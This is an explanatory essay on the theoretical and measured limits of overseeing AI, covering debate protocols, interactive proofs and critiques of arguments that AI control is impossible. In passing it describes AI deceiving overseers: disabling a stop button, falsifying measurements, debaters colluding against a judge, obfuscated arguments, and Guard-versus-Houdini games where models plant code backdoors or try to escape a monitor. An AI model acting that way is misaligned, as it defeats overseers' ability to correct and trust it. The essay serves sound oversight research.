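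Suppose an overseer learns whether an agent has internet access and whether it can read the payroll. The overseer's summary has to keep both facts if a later decision may depend on either one, but one bit is enough if only internet access will ever matter. Wentworth's theorem still concerns optimal regulators, and how much they have to know depends on how many different tasks they may face.

In *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), Jonathan Richens, David Abel and colleagues proved a related result that doesn't require a perfect agent. If an agent can achieve a wide range of goals involving many steps, with a limited rate of failure, anyone who can give it goals and watch its choices can recover an approximate model of its environment. The model becomes more accurate as the goals get longer and the agent fails less often.

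Suppose a robot tries a sticky door 100 times, with a 70% chance of opening it each time. An observer offers the robot a choice between two goals, having the door open at most k times or more than k times. A capable robot picks the second goal when k is well below 70 and the first when k is well above it. The observer can therefore infer the probability implied by the robot's choices from the value of k at which it switches. The proof by Richens and colleagues assumes that the agent can see the full state of an environment whose rules don't change. They also show that the result doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate goals.

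This helps overseers of capable AI agents find out what an agent's choices imply about its environment without reading its weights. It doesn't reveal the agent's own goals, since the observer supplies the goals. It also doesn't show that an overseer needs a detailed model of the AI. That would follow only if the overseer had to be able to make the AI achieve a wide range of complicated goals, but many overseers only aim to keep it within certain limits.

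### Matching the whole system or only the risk

Ashby's setting also shows how much an overseer has to match when many outcomes are acceptable. If k of the 1,024 outcomes are acceptable, and different disturbances still lead to different outcomes under each response, one response can deal with at most k disturbances. The overseer then needs at least 1,024/k responses:

| Acceptable outcomes out of 1,024 | Responses needed, at least | Bits |
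|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 128 | 8 | 3 |
| 512 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0 |

The minimum number of bits depends on the fraction of outcomes that are acceptable, not on the number of outcomes. If a system has a trillion possible disturbances and a trillion possible outcomes, and half the outcomes are acceptable, the minimum is one bit. If only one outcome in a billion is acceptable, it is about 30 bits. These are lower bounds, and an overseer whose responses don't suit the disturbances may need many more. But the law doesn't require an overseer to be as complex as the whole system.

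Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it to the people who deploy them. According to Janssen, part of the argument applies the good regulator theorem to the overseer, concluding that the overseer would need an adequate model of the AI. The theorem doesn't support this step, because it covers only optimal regulators and can be satisfied by extremely crude models. Janssen is more careful and applies the theorem only to supervisors who can sense, decide and affect what happens next.

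Aguirre also stresses speed, comparing the overseers of a superintelligence to a chief executive who works far more slowly than the company. The data-rate theorem supports this point better. If a harmful deviation doubles every second and a person checks once an hour, it can double 3,600 times between checks, so no report to that person could arrive in time. However, a simple automatic controller could keep up using one bit per second if it could measure the deviation. The speed gap therefore shows that people would have to delegate the fast part of oversight to machines they trust, but not that such machines are impossible.

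Aguirre's argument is harder to rebut if the AI acts against its overseers. A capable agent might disable the stop button, falsify the measurements or persuade people not to intervene. Any of these would remove the many-to-one action or the information the overseer depends on. None of these theorems shows whether an AI would and could do this, which depends on its goals and abilities.

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who have developed their argument with Anders Sandberg, consider an AI that keeps learning, maintains itself and affects its surroundings indefinitely. A controller would have to detect, predict and correct the AI's harmful effects on the world, and they argue that there would be far too many for any controller to correct. This resembles Ashby's law, with the AI's possible effects as the disturbances. But their conclusion follows from the law only if different effects need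 different corrections. One correction can deal with many effects, as when an operator shuts down a factory to stop all its emissions. Landry and Ellen would still have to show that an advanced AI's harmful effects don't allow such shared corrections, which is a claim about physics and ecology.

Their demand for safety over unlimited time is also very strict. If a controller has a 0.1% chance of failing each year, the chance that it never fails is about 37% over 1,000 years and approaches zero over longer periods. It also approaches zero for any institution with a constant risk of failure. But if people improve the controller so that the yearly risk halves each year, the total risk over all time stays below 0.2%. The argument therefore needs a reason why the risk can't keep falling, as well as the fact that no controller is perfect.

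None of these information bounds account for the computation needed to choose a response once a regulator has the relevant data. An overseer with a working stop button needs only one bit, whether to press it, but that bit can be extremely hard to compute. Soltanalian's verification problem also has a one-bit answer, safe or unsafe, and finding it is NP-hard even with access to every weight.

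## Checking a stronger system through proofs and debate

An overseer who can't compute an answer may still be able to check it if a more capable system supplies evidence. Finding an input that makes a network misbehave can take an astronomically long search, but anyone given such an input can confirm the misbehavior by running the network once. Complexity theorists have worked out exactly what a weak checker can establish with each of several kinds of help.

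### Certificates and proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean reads a proof written in a formal language and confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by one of a small set of rules. This check doesn't depend on why the steps were chosen. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on October 6, 2026, together with a Lean version. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard. Aaronson also reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new. Lean can confirm that the construction works without being able to invent it.

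AI systems had produced other machine-checked proofs earlier in 2026. In the spring, Aaronson reported in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus had settled nine of Paul Erdős's problems and written its own proofs in Lean. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) notes that the solutions also have Lean versions and that OpenAI put the cost of each at under $2,000. People still have to trust the checker, but it is a fixed program far smaller than the systems that found the proofs.

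A proof checker guarantees only the statement it is given. In Lean, subtracting a natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. If a programmer stores an account balance as a natural number, Lean will accept a one-line proof that no withdrawal ever takes the balance below zero. The proof is valid, but the program may still let people withdraw more than they have.

"Safe" has no formal definition that covers everything people mean by it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of an AI system that drafts contracts. People have to judge whether a clause does what the parties want, and misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. A proof checker can help with the parts of safety that people can specify exactly, such as memory safety or a spending limit.

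### Checking a count with a few random questions

Even a precise claim may have no short proof. Unless NP = coNP, some safe networks have no certificate of safety that a program can check in polynomial time. An interactive proof can help in such cases. The judge asks a prover, which may lie, a series of questions chosen partly at random.

The main technique is the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced in 1990. The lending network that approves applicants with a guarantor, or with both a job and savings, approves five of the eight possible combinations. Suppose a prover claims this and the judge wants to check it without trying all eight.

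The judge first rewrites the rule as a polynomial, g + js − gjs, where each variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The polynomial equals 1 for every approved combination and 0 for the rest, so its sum over all eight combinations is the number approved. Unlike the original rule, it has a value when a variable is some other number, such as 10 or 2.

In the first round, the prover adds up the polynomial over all four combinations of j and s and sends the result, 3g + 1. The judge checks that its values at g = 0 and g = 1 add up to the claimed 5, then picks a random whole number from 0 to 100 to replace g. The prover now has to justify the value of the formula at that number, and the process repeats for j and s:

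| Round | Prover's formula | Values at 0 and 1 | Judge's random choice | Value to justify next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3g + 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 | g = 10 | 31 |
| 2 | 20 − 9j | 20 + 11 = 31 | j = 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 − 18s | 10 − 8 = 2 | s = 3 | −44 |

Finally, the judge evaluates the original polynomial at g = 10, j = 2 and s = 3. This gives 10 + 6 − 60 = −44, the expected value.

A prover who claims the count is 6 needs a false formula in the first round, such as 4g + 1, whose values add up to 6. At g = 10 this gives 41, while the true value is 31, so the prover has to defend another false number in round two. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so each random choice has at most a 1/101 chance of landing where the false and true formulas agree. Over three rounds, the chance that the lie succeeds is below 3%, and the judge can make it far smaller by choosing from a wider range.

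With 300 features, the protocol takes 300 rounds and one evaluation of the polynomial, instead of a check of about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. More complicated rules need longer formulas in each round, but the judge's work stays polynomial. The same method can show that a 3-SAT formula has no satisfying assignments, and therefore that the corresponding network in Soltanalian's reduction is safe. However, every known way for the prover to compute the sums takes exponential time in the worst case.

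### What each kind of help can establish

Adi Shamir extended this method to every problem in PSPACE. It can't go further, because a program with polynomial memory can go through all possible conversations one by one and calculate the best chance that any prover, however intelligent, has of convincing the judge. If the judge is reliable, that calculation settles the question, so the problem was already in PSPACE.

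A judge can verify more with several provers who can't communicate than with one, because it can cross-check their answers, as detectives do when they question suspects in separate rooms. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that such provers can convince a fast judge of exactly the true claims in NEXPTIME. The limit depends on how completely the provers are separated. In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji and colleagues proved that provers who share quantum entanglement can convince a fast judge that any halting program halts, however long it takes.

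Debate replaces random questions with an opponent. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue before a human judge, with each trying to win. In one of their examples, the debaters count primes. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to split the claim, perhaps into four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The other debater, Bob, challenges the second half, which has only two. Alice splits that half again, and after four challenges she has to defend a claim about a single number, such as that 15 is prime. The judge checks that claim, and Alice loses. For numbers of up to 300 bits, the same debate takes 300 challenges and one primality test.

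Irving and colleagues show that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly, the judge runs in polynomial time and the debate has a polynomial number of turns. Such a debate cannot settle any problem outside PSPACE, because a program with polynomial memory can work out who wins.

| Evidence available to a fast judge | What the judge can establish |
|---|---|
| A written certificate | Exactly NP |
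| Answers from one prover to random questions | Exactly PSPACE |
| Answers from several separated provers to random questions | Exactly NEXPTIME |
| A debate between two perfect opponents | Exactly PSPACE |

These are large gains over what a fast judge is thought to be able to compute alone. But nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, so even the claim that debate adds anything rests on a widely believed but unproven assumption. A judge can't decide the halting problem in any of the four rows, because these classes contain only decidable problems.

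### How little the judge has to read

Human judges have limited time, so how much of a debate they must read also matters. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this as the number of bits the judge inspects. Suppose the question is what a circuit with a million gates outputs. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads 20 bits to identify the gate, one for its claimed value and two for the values of its inputs, which makes 23 bits. For a circuit with a trillion gates, the judge reads only 43.

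A counting argument gives a matching lower limit on how much the judge must read. If the judge reads ℓ bits, choosing each in light of the earlier ones, the verdict can depend on at most 2^ℓ positions, so a judge needs at least 20 bits when the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the problems a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a slight extension of PSPACE that allows different advice for each input length. A judge who reads this little can therefore settle essentially the same problems as one who reads more, as long as Bob always finds the error.

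### Debaters with limited computing power

No real AI system plays perfectly, and even the prime-counting debate requires difficult computation. To choose the right half to challenge, Bob has to know how many primes each half contains, and there is no known fast method for computing this exactly. In the 2018 theorem, the honest debater can use exponential time, which real systems don't have.

The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues removes this requirement for a smaller class of problems. The honest debater needs only polynomial time and wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The judge needs only a constant number of human judgements, however many steps the argument has. In the simplest version, Alice writes out the complete reasoning, Bob points to one mistake, and a person checks that step.

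The paper also explains why debate, which ends in a question that people can answer, suits human judgement better than interactive proofs do. The theorem that one prover can reach PSPACE fails when the computation includes questions to a black box, such as a person. The sum-check example gives some idea of why. A loan officer can assess an applicant with or without a guarantor, but not one whose guarantor value is 10.

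People also disagree, so the paper extends the result to probabilistic judgements. In one example, an AI reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes a study as flawed. It predicts that three quarters of people would agree. If Bob disputes the prediction, the judge polls people and compares their answers with it.

The number of human judgements needed then depends on K, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to small changes in these probabilities. Shifting each of them by up to one percentage point can shift the conclusion's probability by at most K points, and the number of judgements grows with K². An argument with T steps can have a K as large as about T, and the method saves effort only if K is well below √T. Even with K = 1, the protocol as written would need about 20 million judgements on the disputed step, which is far from practical, although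 a tighter analysis could presumably reduce that number.

The more basic restriction is that the full argument must be one that people could check by reading all of it, given enough time. Doubly-efficient debate does not help if an AI reaches a correct conclusion through reasoning that cannot be written as such an argument.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Shorter debates, in which Alice reveals only the disputed part of an argument, have a different problem. Suppose x is the product of two huge secret primes and Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. She can make this false claim without being able to find a factor herself. Bob can confirm with a fast primality test that a factor exists, but to challenge the right interval, he would have to factor x, which nobody knows how to do quickly.

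This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it arose in debate experiments. In this case, a sensible judge could let Bob present the primality test as a counterargument. The worry is about questions where no such test exists or the judge can't follow it.

In the version of debate that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Alice still divides the claim into subclaims, but Bob only estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice must then pick one estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. If exactly one of four subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob gives each a 1/4 chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, where Bob's estimate is off by only 1/4. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error shrinks to 1/16. Alice's reward depends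 on the size of the error, so she gets very little for an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

Bob's estimates can be wrong as long as Alice can't systematically tell them from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can achieve this with somewhat more computation than Alice uses. The amount depends heavily on the number of subclaims in each round, because each additional subclaim multiplies the computation Bob needs by at least eight.

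The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. An honest Alice is sure to do well only if the argument is stable, which means that small doubts about the subclaims create only small doubts about the conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. For example, if two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, overturning the majority requires discrediting a quarter of the positive studies, so ρ = 4. The main theorem in the first version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability, and a revision in July 2026 corrected it.

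Ordinary step-by-step proofs do badly by this measure. Suppose Alice splits a proof of 1,024 steps in half ten times. An error in either half ruins the conclusion, so ρ = 2, and the theorem guarantees an honest Alice a payoff of only 1/2¹¹, or 1/2,048. To keep a dishonest Alice's payoff below that, Bob needs computation that grows with 2,048², which is over four million and far more than checking all 1,024 steps. The protocol still saves people time, because they judge only the last claim, but it saves the debaters time only when arguments have plenty of redundant support.

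If training succeeds, the theorem guarantees that Alice answers correctly on all but a small fraction of questions from a given distribution. Like the statistical bounds on testing, this guarantee does not rule out a rare but catastrophic wrong answer.

### Judges that make mistakes

A small gap in the judge's knowledge can decide a debate. Suppose the judge can correctly tell whether any number below 128 is prime, except 91, which looks prime but equals 7 × 13. There are 31 primes below 128. If Alice claims there are 32 and counts 91 among them, every honest challenge leads to 91, and the judge rules for Alice. The judge is right about more than 99% of the numbers but still rules wrongly every time, because a dishonest debater can steer the debate to the number the judge gets wrong.

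Irving and colleagues expected people to have such weak spots, including a tendency to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. They suggested a majority vote among several judges, which helps with careless slips but not with mistakes that most people share. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) leave open whether any debate protocol can tolerate a judge who is wrong about a limited set of questions. The debaters might also cooperate to deceive the judge, which the theorems exclude by assuming that one debater's gain is always the other's loss.

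Developers increasingly use trained models as judges, and these models have to learn which reasoning to accept. As the first section explained, a learner that must never approve a bad step can wrongly reject many good ones. *Verify to Amplify* studies the range between perfect soundness and treating both kinds of error alike, and shows that allowing one more wrong approval can eliminate any number of wrong rejections. Suppose exactly one possible step is faulty, but the learner doesn't know which. A learner that may approve one bad step can accept every step until it approves the faulty one and learns which it is.

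Whether that one approval is tolerable depends on what it permits. A wrong step in a draft proof does little harm if another check follows, but a single approved attack on a power grid could be a disaster.

A good verifier can also turn a weak generator into a strong one. Suppose a model finds the correct next step in a proof 10% of the time, and the proof has 20 steps. Its chance of producing the whole proof in one attempt is 10⁻²⁰. With a perfect verifier and up to 73 attempts at each step, it succeeds more than 99% of the time, using at most 1,460 attempts. But if the verifier approves just 1% of wrong steps, about 8% of the approved steps are wrong, because wrong candidates are nine times as common as correct ones. Over 20 steps, the chance of approving at least one wrong step is 82%. *Verify to Amplify* therefore puts more weight on limiting wrong approvals than wrong rejections, since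 the generator can usually try again after a correct step is rejected.

### How much people and AI systems must communicate

Debate settles one question at a time. Nayebi (2026) asks how much people and AI systems must communicate to agree on many objectives at once, in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*. The model has N agents, human or AI, and M objectives, each of which scores every possible state of the world from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, with high probability, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε on every objective. The agents are perfectly rational and honest and have unlimited computing power, so Nayebi argues that real cases can only be harder.

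The lower bounds depend on what kind of communication the theorem covers. Here D is the number of states and ν, between 0 and 1, measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are:

| Protocols covered | Bits needed in the worst case, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| All | M · N² · log(1/ε) |
| Those that don't leave the agents' beliefs further apart than at the start | M · N² · (ν + log(1/ε)) |
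| Those that first establish shared beliefs about the states, with each bit shifting the evidence only by a limited factor | M · N² · (Dν + log(1/ε)) |

For 100 objectives, ten agents and a tolerance of 1%, the first bound is only about 66,000 bits, or 8 kilobytes, ignoring the constant factor. The second adds almost nothing, because ν is at most 1. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, but the first bound supports this only if the number of objectives is enormous, for instance if every state of the world needs its own.

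The factor N² is also questionable. The proof in an earlier version, Nayebi (2025), adds up the bits that each pair of agents needs, so it counts a message more than once if the message serves several pairs. For example, if ten agents want to agree on the average of their private numbers, nine can send their numbers to the tenth, which sends the average back to each of them. That takes 18 messages, although there are 45 pairs.

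Only the third bound can become impossible to meet. If a state consists of 100 yes-or-no facts, D is about 10³⁰, and no channel could carry that many bits. However, the theorem applies only when the agents' initial knowledge has a special structure and their protocol reconciles their beliefs about the states before they turn to the objective. An efficient protocol would be designed to skip that step, much as debaters address only the point in dispute. Nayebi also recommends narrowing the task by agreeing on a small set of objectives and concentrating on the states that matter most for safety.

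Agreement doesn't guarantee safety, because two agents can agree exactly about a plan's value and both be wrong. Safety can also require very little agreement, as when an overseer only wants a system to stay within a budget and shut down on request.

### Measured success in oversight games

Experiments can show how well a weaker model oversees a stronger one. In an early test by Irving and colleagues, two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw only six pixels in total. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The judge was a simple program, and the agents could not falsify the pixels they revealed.

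In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight. They played many pairs of models against each other and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. They then fitted lines to show how these ratings rise with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two replies they prefer.

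They also calculated the odds for a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point in both roles. A Guard facing a Houdini 800 points above it in general ability wins 9% of the time. If the chain covers that gap in two steps of 400, each step succeeds half the time, so both succeed 25% of the time. Four steps give 33%, but eight give 27%, because every step has to succeed.

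For a gap of 400 points in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates with the best number of steps:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a secret attacker among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots a hidden malfunction in a program | 10.0% |
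| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is the highest, but a judge who tossed a coin would score 50%, while random play almost never wins the other games. All four figures come from extending the fitted lines rather than running the chains, and they assume that skill keeps rising in a straight line.

In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis won more often mainly because their backdoors worked, not because the backdoors were harder to notice. In the debates, the experimenters assigned one side to argue for the wrong answer, and the judge couldn't see the source text. In the theorems' protocol, by contrast, a debater may choose what to defend, and the argument narrows to something the judge can check. The experiment therefore measures how well particular models persuade and detect, and provides little evidence about how well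 the recursive protocols would work.

The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also well behind those of late 2026, and they acted deceptively only because their prompts told them to. Current models could have quite different ratings as both Guards and Houdinis. The method should still be useful, since it measures whether overseers or evaders gain more as models improve. In debate and the wargame, general ability helped the Guard and made little difference to the Houdini, while in Backdoor Code it helped the Houdini more than the Guard.

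## From a theorem to a claim about a real tool

Most limit results concern one kind of tool and one guarantee. Several writers draw from them the much broader conclusion that nobody will be able to control advanced AI. That inference needs further premises, which contain most of its weaknesses.

### Yampolskiy's argument from unsolvable sub-problems

Yampolskiy gives the best-known version of the argument in *On Controllability of AI*. It has two premises:

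1. To control an advanced AI, people must solve certain sub-problems, such as predicting, explaining and verifying its behaviour.
2. Theorists have proved that these sub-problems are unsolvable.

If both are true, control is impossible. Yampolskiy adds that a solution to the control problem would mean that several established theorems were wrong.

The argument works only if "solve" means the same thing in both premises. The theorems rule out complete solutions, such as a checker that is right about every program or a predictor that is right about every decision, so control would have to require a complete solution too. But Yampolskiy defines the control problem as how people can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence, and that definition doesn't require predicting every decision correctly. Similarly, finding the shortest route through a set of stops is NP-hard,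 but a delivery company with 100 stops only needs a route that gets the parcels delivered by evening.

Some of his evidence comes from control theory, in which a system is "controllable" if an input signal can move it into any of its possible configurations. Many systems are not. Suppose one pipe fills two identical tanks at the same rate. The tap can't change the difference between their water levels, so the system is uncontrollable, but closing the tap still stops both tanks from overflowing.

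Yampolskiy also quotes Ashby on regulators that respond only to their own errors. A thermostat detects that a house is cooling only after the temperature has dropped, so if it held the temperature perfectly steady, it would have no information about when to heat. Ashby correctly concluded that such a regulator can never be 100% efficient, but a thermostat that keeps the temperature within half a degree is good enough to keep the people in the house comfortable.

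Yampolskiy sets out to prove that nobody can have both complete control and complete safety with 100% certainty, which is a narrower claim than the headline conclusion. He accepts that people could give up some capability for some control, and that the resulting system could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk.

### Which worst case

Yampolskiy concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. He reasons that anyone who could control that system could also control simpler ones. But if no one can control it, simpler systems might still be controllable, and he leaves those for future work. He expects technological progress to force people to face the hardest case eventually, with only one attempt. No theorem about tools can support that expectation, because it is a forecast about what people will build.

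"Worst case" also has a different meaning in the theorems, where it refers to the hardest member of a mathematical class, such as a program that contains a copy of its own checker. Such a program can be short and unintelligent, while a very capable system may be easy to check for some properties. Yampolskiy remarks that the problem of controlling deterministic systems is theoretically solvable. This is difficult to reconcile with using the halting problem as evidence, because that problem is about deterministic programs.

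Yao (2025) defends worst-case analysis in *The Alignment Trap* by arguing that capable systems search for loopholes, so unusual situations come up more often than they would by chance. This is a good reason to judge a system by its worst inputs, but not to assume that the system is the hardest one in its class to verify. A system could be that hard to verify if its predecessor designed it to resist inspection, but overseers could then refuse to run a successor they can't check.

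One proof that Yampolskiy quotes concerns all the world's AI systems together. Even if developers verify that an AI is safe, anyone who obtains a copy can remove its safeguards and distribute the result, so verifying one system never makes every system safe. This is correct, but a better verifier wouldn't solve the problem. Solving it would require controlling who can obtain and run such systems.

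### Partial safety when the stakes are existential

Yampolskiy answers the objection that partial solutions may be enough by writing that "there is no such thing as partial safety" when the potential impact is existential. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out a longer, spoken version of his argument as numbered premises. He argues that existential risks, unlike cybersecurity failures, allow no second chance. Permanent safety, in his view, would be like writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. He adds that a self-modifying system can always store parts of its code outside itself, where guarantees about the original no longer apply.

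The lack of a second chance is a strong reason to demand evidence before deployment, but it doesn't make all imperfect systems equally bad. A system with a 1% chance of causing human extinction is much safer than one with a 50% chance, and the high stakes make that difference more important. People may still reasonably decide that 1% is far too high.

The comparison with bug-free software sets a higher standard than safety requires. A lift with a faulty floor display has a bug, but its brakes can still stop it from falling. Storing code elsewhere is a more serious concern. It defeats a guarantee only if the system can write code where the overseer doesn't check and then get a machine to run it, which is a reason to restrict both abilities.

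Engineers in other fields accept small risks of disaster. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, notes that commercial aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Navaie doesn't propose that number for AI, which lacks comparable accident statistics, well-defined failure modes and stable conditions. But Navaie does apply to AI the principle that a safety claim needs stronger evidence when failure would be more severe and harder to reverse.

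The acceptable failure rate may have to be extremely low. Yao calculates that an AI making 1,000 decisions a second, with a catastrophic failure rate of one in a billion decisions, would cause a catastrophe about every 11.6 days. A rate per decision can therefore be very misleading, but the acceptable rate is still above zero.

In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider argues that we cannot completely control an AI, which would mean fully predicting its actions and having it obey safety requirements in every possible scenario. But Haider still recommends managing the risk and accepting a small error rate. To conclude instead that advanced AI is too dangerous to build, one would have to show that no achievable error rate is low enough, and that depends on facts about particular systems and safeguards.

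### Whether impossibility carries over to small errors

Yao's *The Alignment Trap* argues that the perfectly safe settings of a network's weights have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume in the space of all possible settings, just as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper. Yao tries to extend this to imperfectly safe systems with the "ε-Bound Inheritance Theorem", which states that for every ε > 0, the settings with an error of at most ε also have measure zero.

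The theorem has four conditions:

- The original impossibility argument uses only properties of the weights and never the special value ε = 0.
- The sets and functions in the argument are measurable, so that their volumes are well defined.
- The error changes continuously as the weights change.
- The original argument shows that all settings are unsafe, except for a set of measure zero.

The proof doesn't work. It picks an error δ smaller than ε for which the safe settings have measure zero, and then claims that all settings with an error of at most ε also have an error of at most δ. Only the converse holds, since a system with an error of 0.01 doesn't meet a limit of 0.001. The proof also takes the existence of δ from a "Lemma A.3" that the paper doesn't contain.

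The conclusion is false in simple cases, so a better proof wouldn't help. Suppose a system has one weight w between −1 and 1, and its error is the distance of w from 0. Only w = 0 is perfectly safe, and a single point has measure zero. But every w between −0.01 and 0.01 has an error of at most 0.01, and these values make up 1% of the range. More generally, suppose the weights can be any real numbers and at least one setting is perfectly safe. The theorem's own continuity condition then implies that all settings close enough to it have an error below ε, and these settings fill a region with positive volume.

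An argument that never relies on ε = 0 must already cover positive errors, so the theorem adds nothing to it. This counts against the objection that the first condition excludes this example because the argument about the single point relies on the error being exactly zero.

Yao's own simulation conflicts with the theorem too. Among 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%, which is a small but nonzero share. The small share is also little evidence about trained systems, because training doesn't pick weights at random and can produce a good chess player even though random weights almost never do.

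In a separate theorem in *The Alignment Trap*, Yao proves that verifying a system with m yes-or-no inputs is coNP-complete when the tolerated error rate is below 2⁻ᵐ, the rate produced by one bad combination of inputs. This threshold falls as inputs are added, which contradicts Yao's claim that a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ is below it for any sufficiently complex system. A tolerance of 10⁻⁹ is below 2⁻ᵐ only when m is at most 29, and a computer can then test every combination, since there are at most 537 million. With 300 inputs, the theorem covers only tolerances below about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹.

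For larger tolerances, an overseer can test the system on random inputs. A tolerance of one failure in a billion inputs requires about three billion tests, and a system that fails on one input in 100 billion will pass them all 97% of the time. When a system's failure rate is very close to the tolerance, it can still be hard to tell whether it is above or below, but an overseer rarely needs that much precision. The main obstacles affect all sampling, such as the cost of the tests and whether they resemble actual use.

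### Building and checking a limit argument

Ellen says in *Fundamental Controllability Limits* that research on such limits should check both the empirical premises and the formal reasoning. One way to do this is to build the argument in steps. One could do this for the claim that no overseer can check a system larger than itself, which a theorem by Pérez-Acle seems to support.

1. Name the system class, the property, the guarantee and the access. Here the class is all programs that use at most m bits of memory, and the property is that a program never opens the safe. The guarantee is a correct verdict on every program in the class. The checker can read the code and take as long as it likes.
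2. Find a problem that theorists already know is hard and translate it into the oversight task, making sure that the translated cases belong to the class. In this example the contrarian program, which runs its own checker and defies the verdict, does the job directly. It takes as much memory as the checker, plus an overhead of c bits that depends on the length of the checker's code. If the total fits into m bits, the checker is wrong about a program in the class. A checker that is always right therefore needs more than m − c bits.
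3. Relax each choice in turn. The checker can be much smaller if it only has to search the code for the command that opens the safe, or if it may reject any program that comes without a proof. It can also be small if a larger system helps it, because the contrarian program would then have to run the helper as well. Taking away access to the code only makes the task harder.
4. Look for a tool that reaches the bound. Running a copy of the program alongside a step counter takes about 2m bits, so for a short checker the bound is within about a factor of two of the best possible. A wide gap would mean that theorists might still find a better tool or a stronger bound.
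5. Ask whether the argument would also condemn a pocket calculator or a verified operating system. Consider a short program that fills a trillion bits of memory with zeros and stops. Anyone who reads it can see that it never opens the safe, and the reader doesn't need a trillion bits of memory. The theorem is true, but the broad claim is false.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) concludes that whatever policy an organisation sets for what users may ask an AI system, some forbidden prompts will get past the guardrails. The proof has a gap. It adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to show that for any checker there is a true statement it can't confirm, namely that no program shorter than a certain length can output a particular prompt. But a guardrail never has to confirm that. If the policy forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb", for example, a filter that searches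 for the word is always right, even though the theorem still applies to it. Recognising harmful requests in general is much harder, but the proof doesn't address that problem.

Gumbau Mezquita prefers "unverifiable" to "undecidable" because it covers both questions that no algorithm can answer and questions that only take too long to answer. The word is accurate, but using it for both obscures a difference that affects what an overseer should do. Limiting memory or inputs helps with questions that no algorithm can answer, while questions that take too long call for a system with a simpler structure, or a certificate.

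Another of Yao's theorems shows why a better tool is worth looking for. It describes a system that acts catastrophically whenever a secret cryptographic function of the input equals 1, which happens for about half of all inputs. Testing ten random inputs would expose this system with 99.9% probability, even though Yao argues that checking its safety takes exponential effort.

The opening argument of *The Alignment Trap* rules out too much. Yao reasons that developers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for a task, yet they could supply complete examples of a safety rule only if they had such a list. By the same reasoning, no network could learn to recognise cats. An argument that also rules out something harmless that already works may contain a correct theorem, but it needs another premise that is true of advanced AI and not of the harmless case, such as that the system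 could try to deceive its overseers.

### What each result assumes

Relaxing the assumptions has a different effect on each of the main results:

| Result | Key assumption | Does it stand in December 2026? | What changes without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker is right about every program | Unlimited memory, and no refusals | Real machines have finite memory, and checkers may refuse | Sound checkers exist, but they reject some safe programs |
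| No exact verifier is fast on every ReLU network | P ≠ NP | Open, widely believed | Exact verification over a box takes polynomial time |
| For a fixed number of layers, trying every region is essentially the best exact method | ETH | Refuted in October 2026 | The proof of optimality fails, but nobody has found a faster method |
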